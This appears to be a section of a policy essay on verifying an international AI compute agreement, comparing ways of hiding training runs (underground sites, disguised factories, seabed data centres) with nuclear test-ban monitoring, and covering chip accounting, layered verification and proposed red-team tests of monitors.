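Daley compares cavity decoupling with ways to evade a compute threshold to make a political point. He expects opponents of an agreement to present every hypothetical method of evasion as proof that nobody could verify it. The AI literature does not appear to develop the physical comparisons made here, which match a cavity with a shielded building, a mine blast with a factory's power use, space with the seabed, and excavated rock with chips. These comparisons are useful only where the mechanisms are similar.

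A cavity can muffle a nuclear test because the explosion is over almost at once and most of its energy can stay underground as heat. A data centre cannot store its heat this way for long, because the chips would overheat. A cluster drawing 10 megawatts for 29 days, long enough for 10²⁵ operations, releases 2.5 × 10¹³ joules, the energy of a 6-kiloton explosion. A run of 10²⁶ operations releases the energy of a 60-kiloton explosion. Walls or rock can change where the heat comes out, but they cannot reduce it 70-fold, the way Sterling's cavity reduced seismic waves.

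Data centres give off heat, so Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising for finding concealed ones. But the heat emerges over weeks, at a rate that many factories match, so monitors could measure it without learning what produced it. For a suspected underground site, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest seismic sensors, which could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. These sensors work only near the source, so monitors could use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

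Disguising a data centre as a factory is more like disguising a nuclear test as a mine blast. In both cases, monitors could detect the activity without identifying it. The data centre's electricity records would show a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

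Monitors looking for hidden compute have an advantage over seismologists because they can keep examining a suspect building, whereas a blast is over in seconds and leaves only a recording. Analysts can photograph the building repeatedly, ask to visit, or compare its power use with its deliveries and products. A data center disguised as a paper mill would soon attract attention if it shipped no paper.

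A state could also hide a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, much as a tester might use a real mine blast to mask a nuclear explosion. Monitors could compare the site's power use with the work its operator reports. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that, in its main case, this check could miss covert work equal to about two-thirds of the site's maximum declared computing rate, even if monitors knew which number format the work used. Under conditions much more favourable to monitors, the share that could be missed falls to about 6 percent, equivalent to 6,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

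Hiding a nuclear test in an earthquake has no good counterpart in AI training, because an earthquake's waves provide cover for minutes and the training runs in the table above last from days to years.

### Data centres on the seabed

Few instruments monitor the sea, so it appeals to someone hiding computers for much the same reason that space once appealed to nuclear testers. Seawater also provides free cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater.

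Companies have already put computers on the seabed. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts and had none of the graphics processors that AI training relies on. A site with 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much power.

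Teague and colleagues found that existing cables could deliver the power and that seawater could remove the heat. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. To fix many faults, someone has to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. A state could install spare equipment instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

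A finished underwater site would be hard to detect. In most open coastal water, its heat would warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies. In a calm, sheltered inlet, the warming might reach 0.7°C or more, which would be easier to notice. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick this up, which usually means inside the state's own territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a recording would not identify the source.

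The test-ban treaty's hydroacoustic stations would probably not help detect an underwater data centre, because they rely on sound carried by deep water. Existing underwater data centres sit in shallow coastal water, where sound travels much less efficiently.

Monitors would have a better chance of detecting such a site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels. Repair ships would also have to keep returning once training began. As with tests in deep space, the preparations would be expensive and easier to see than the forbidden activity.

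The comparison fails on attribution. Nobody has proved who caused the 1979 Vela flash, but finding an underwater data centre like those companies have built would probably reveal its owner, because a cable connects it to shore.

Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, because equipment there would be much harder to maintain. This seems right, though it depends on how often training clusters need repairs by hand, and reliable underwater robots would weaken the argument.

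### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

A large cavity is easiest to detect while miners are digging it, because they have to remove so much rock or brine. The nearest equivalent to digging for AI is acquiring the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that monitors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because a capable state that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide the cluster. A cluster of that size needs about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes.

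The supply chain for AI chips has few producers, which helps the monitors. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for making AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

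Chips that already exist are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and the rest belong to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

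A million chips as powerful as the H100 could fill 100 clusters of 10,000. A single cluster of that size would hold only about one in 2,000 of the world's chips, so a global count would have to be at least that accurate to rule it out. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

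Chip accounting should become easier once an agreement is in force. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, a hidden stock can't grow, and some of it will wear out. A state planning to cheat would therefore do best to hide chips before signing. That makes its first declaration of chips especially important, and monitors would need old sales records to check it.

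*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the chain of custody by inspecting random samples of chips. Random inspection works well against large diversions. Suppose a state declares 1 million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Sampling cannot reveal chips that the state never declared, because the inspector chooses only from the declared list.

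### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues do not rely on chip counts alone. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- **Security features inside the chips**, which could record what each chip does or stop it running unapproved work.
- **Network taps**, which would copy some of the data passing between chips so that monitors could compare it with the declared work.
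- **Sensors outside the chips**, which would measure power use and other physical signals.
- **Whistleblower programmes**, which would protect and reward employees who report violations.
- **Interviews** with staff.
- **National intelligence**, including spies and intercepted communications.

The three technical layers mostly check sites that monitors can already reach. Against a hidden site, they would depend on tracking chips or on building chips that cannot run without permission. The security needed for this does not yet exist, and Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace millions of chips to get it. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could hide its sites from satellites.

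The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 on Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. As with a secret nuclear test, any participant could leak the secret. But a secret project would choose its staff more carefully than a company does, and AI systems may take over much of the work, so whistleblowing is likely to become less reliable over time.

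Baker and colleagues point out that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Excellent sensors in declared data centres would do little good if a state could hide 50,000 chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion and expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds drop.

### Where the comparison with nuclear tests fails

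**AI training sends no signal across borders on its own.** An underground nuclear explosion, by contrast, sends waves to foreign seismic stations whether or not the tester agrees. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a global monitoring network that borrows from the test-ban system. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators volunteer. The state or its companies would control much of this information and could falsify it, or withhold it as Russia apparently did with its radionuclide data in 2019.

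**A training run can be divided.** Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips may be able to do the work of one cluster of 100,000, whereas twenty 50-tonne explosions can't replace a 1-kiloton test, because the designer needs to see the device work at full yield. Scher and Thiergart think states would accept the loss of efficiency, which they illustrate with a 30 percent increase in cost. Each site would be below the 10-megawatt limit. However, the risk of detection grows with each added site, as it does with each test in a secret series. If each site had an independent 90 percent chance of escaping detection, all twenty would escape only 12 percent of the time.

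**Most large-scale computing is lawful.** Hardly anything except a nuclear weapon releases a kiloton of energy underground in an instant, but chips that could train a forbidden model can also run a permitted one, and the building looks the same either way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the same point by contrasting chips with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use. Investigators who find a data centre would therefore still need to find out what its chips are being used for.

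**The computing power needed to train a given model falls each year.** A one-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1963, but better training methods let AI developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls about threefold a year, and warn that automated AI research could speed this up. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train it in 290 days now, in about a month two years from now, and in about three days four years from now. A fixed threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to prevent.

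An agreement could also restrict research into better training methods, but research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to create about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Confirming that a method works at full scale often takes much more computing power, so monitors have a better chance of detecting it.

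Gan shows how growing computing power would also shorten the time available to respond. In his model, two countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six. As that time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to deter cheating, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. Gan's numbers are illustrative assumptions, but the problem would arise in any pause that let computing power grow.

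The time limit matters more for AI than for nuclear tests, because a training run produces a model that the state can use and copy immediately. Daley argues that detection after that point provides information but no warning. The ban at 10²⁴ operations requires especially fast detection, because a state with 10,000 chips could break it in about the time that a test-ban radionuclide station takes to collect and measure one air sample.

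Secret nuclear facilities are in some ways a better comparison than nuclear tests because, like AI training, they run for long periods and resemble lawful industry. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well monitors have found them. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. States then gave the agency stronger powers, and Baker found no known major failure where the strongest version of the system applied. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would risk missing undeclared ones in the same way.

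### Testing the monitors

Researchers have called for red-team exercises, in which one group tries to defeat a monitoring system so that another can fix its weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues listed them as future work in 2024. Baker and colleagues proposed pilot projects, followed by red-teaming by intelligence agencies or through an international competition, and only then large-scale manufacture of the equipment. In August 2026 Daley called for tests with agreed assumptions, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. He suggested keeping the most sensitive methods secret so that publishing the results doesn't help anyone cheat.

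As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from such an exercise for a complete AI verification system. Baker and colleagues tested their own proposals on paper and discussed them with experts in 18 interviews. The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in a pilot that used secure chips to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic, but everyone involved was cooperating. Clymer's classifier and Epoch AI's catalogue provide some evidence about finding ordinary data centres. None of this measures how often monitors would find a site that a state was trying to hide.

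In a fairly simple first exercise, organisers could give a search team satellite images and power records for a region with a few known data centres, without revealing their number or locations. They could then count the sites the team missed at each size. They would also need to count the factories and lawful data centres it wrongly reported, since the Kara Sea case showed how much trouble a false accusation can cause. Even if none of the sites were hidden, a few dozen examples between 1 and 20 megawatts would give a much better estimate of the detection limit than the present one, which is based on four missed sites.

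Test-ban monitoring developed through this kind of work. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which was developing and testing ideas long before governments agreed on the CTBT. The work took two decades, and the ideas later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. He argues that AI is changing too quickly for a programme that slow, and recommends short rounds of testing that could begin in national or unofficial groups before formal negotiations.
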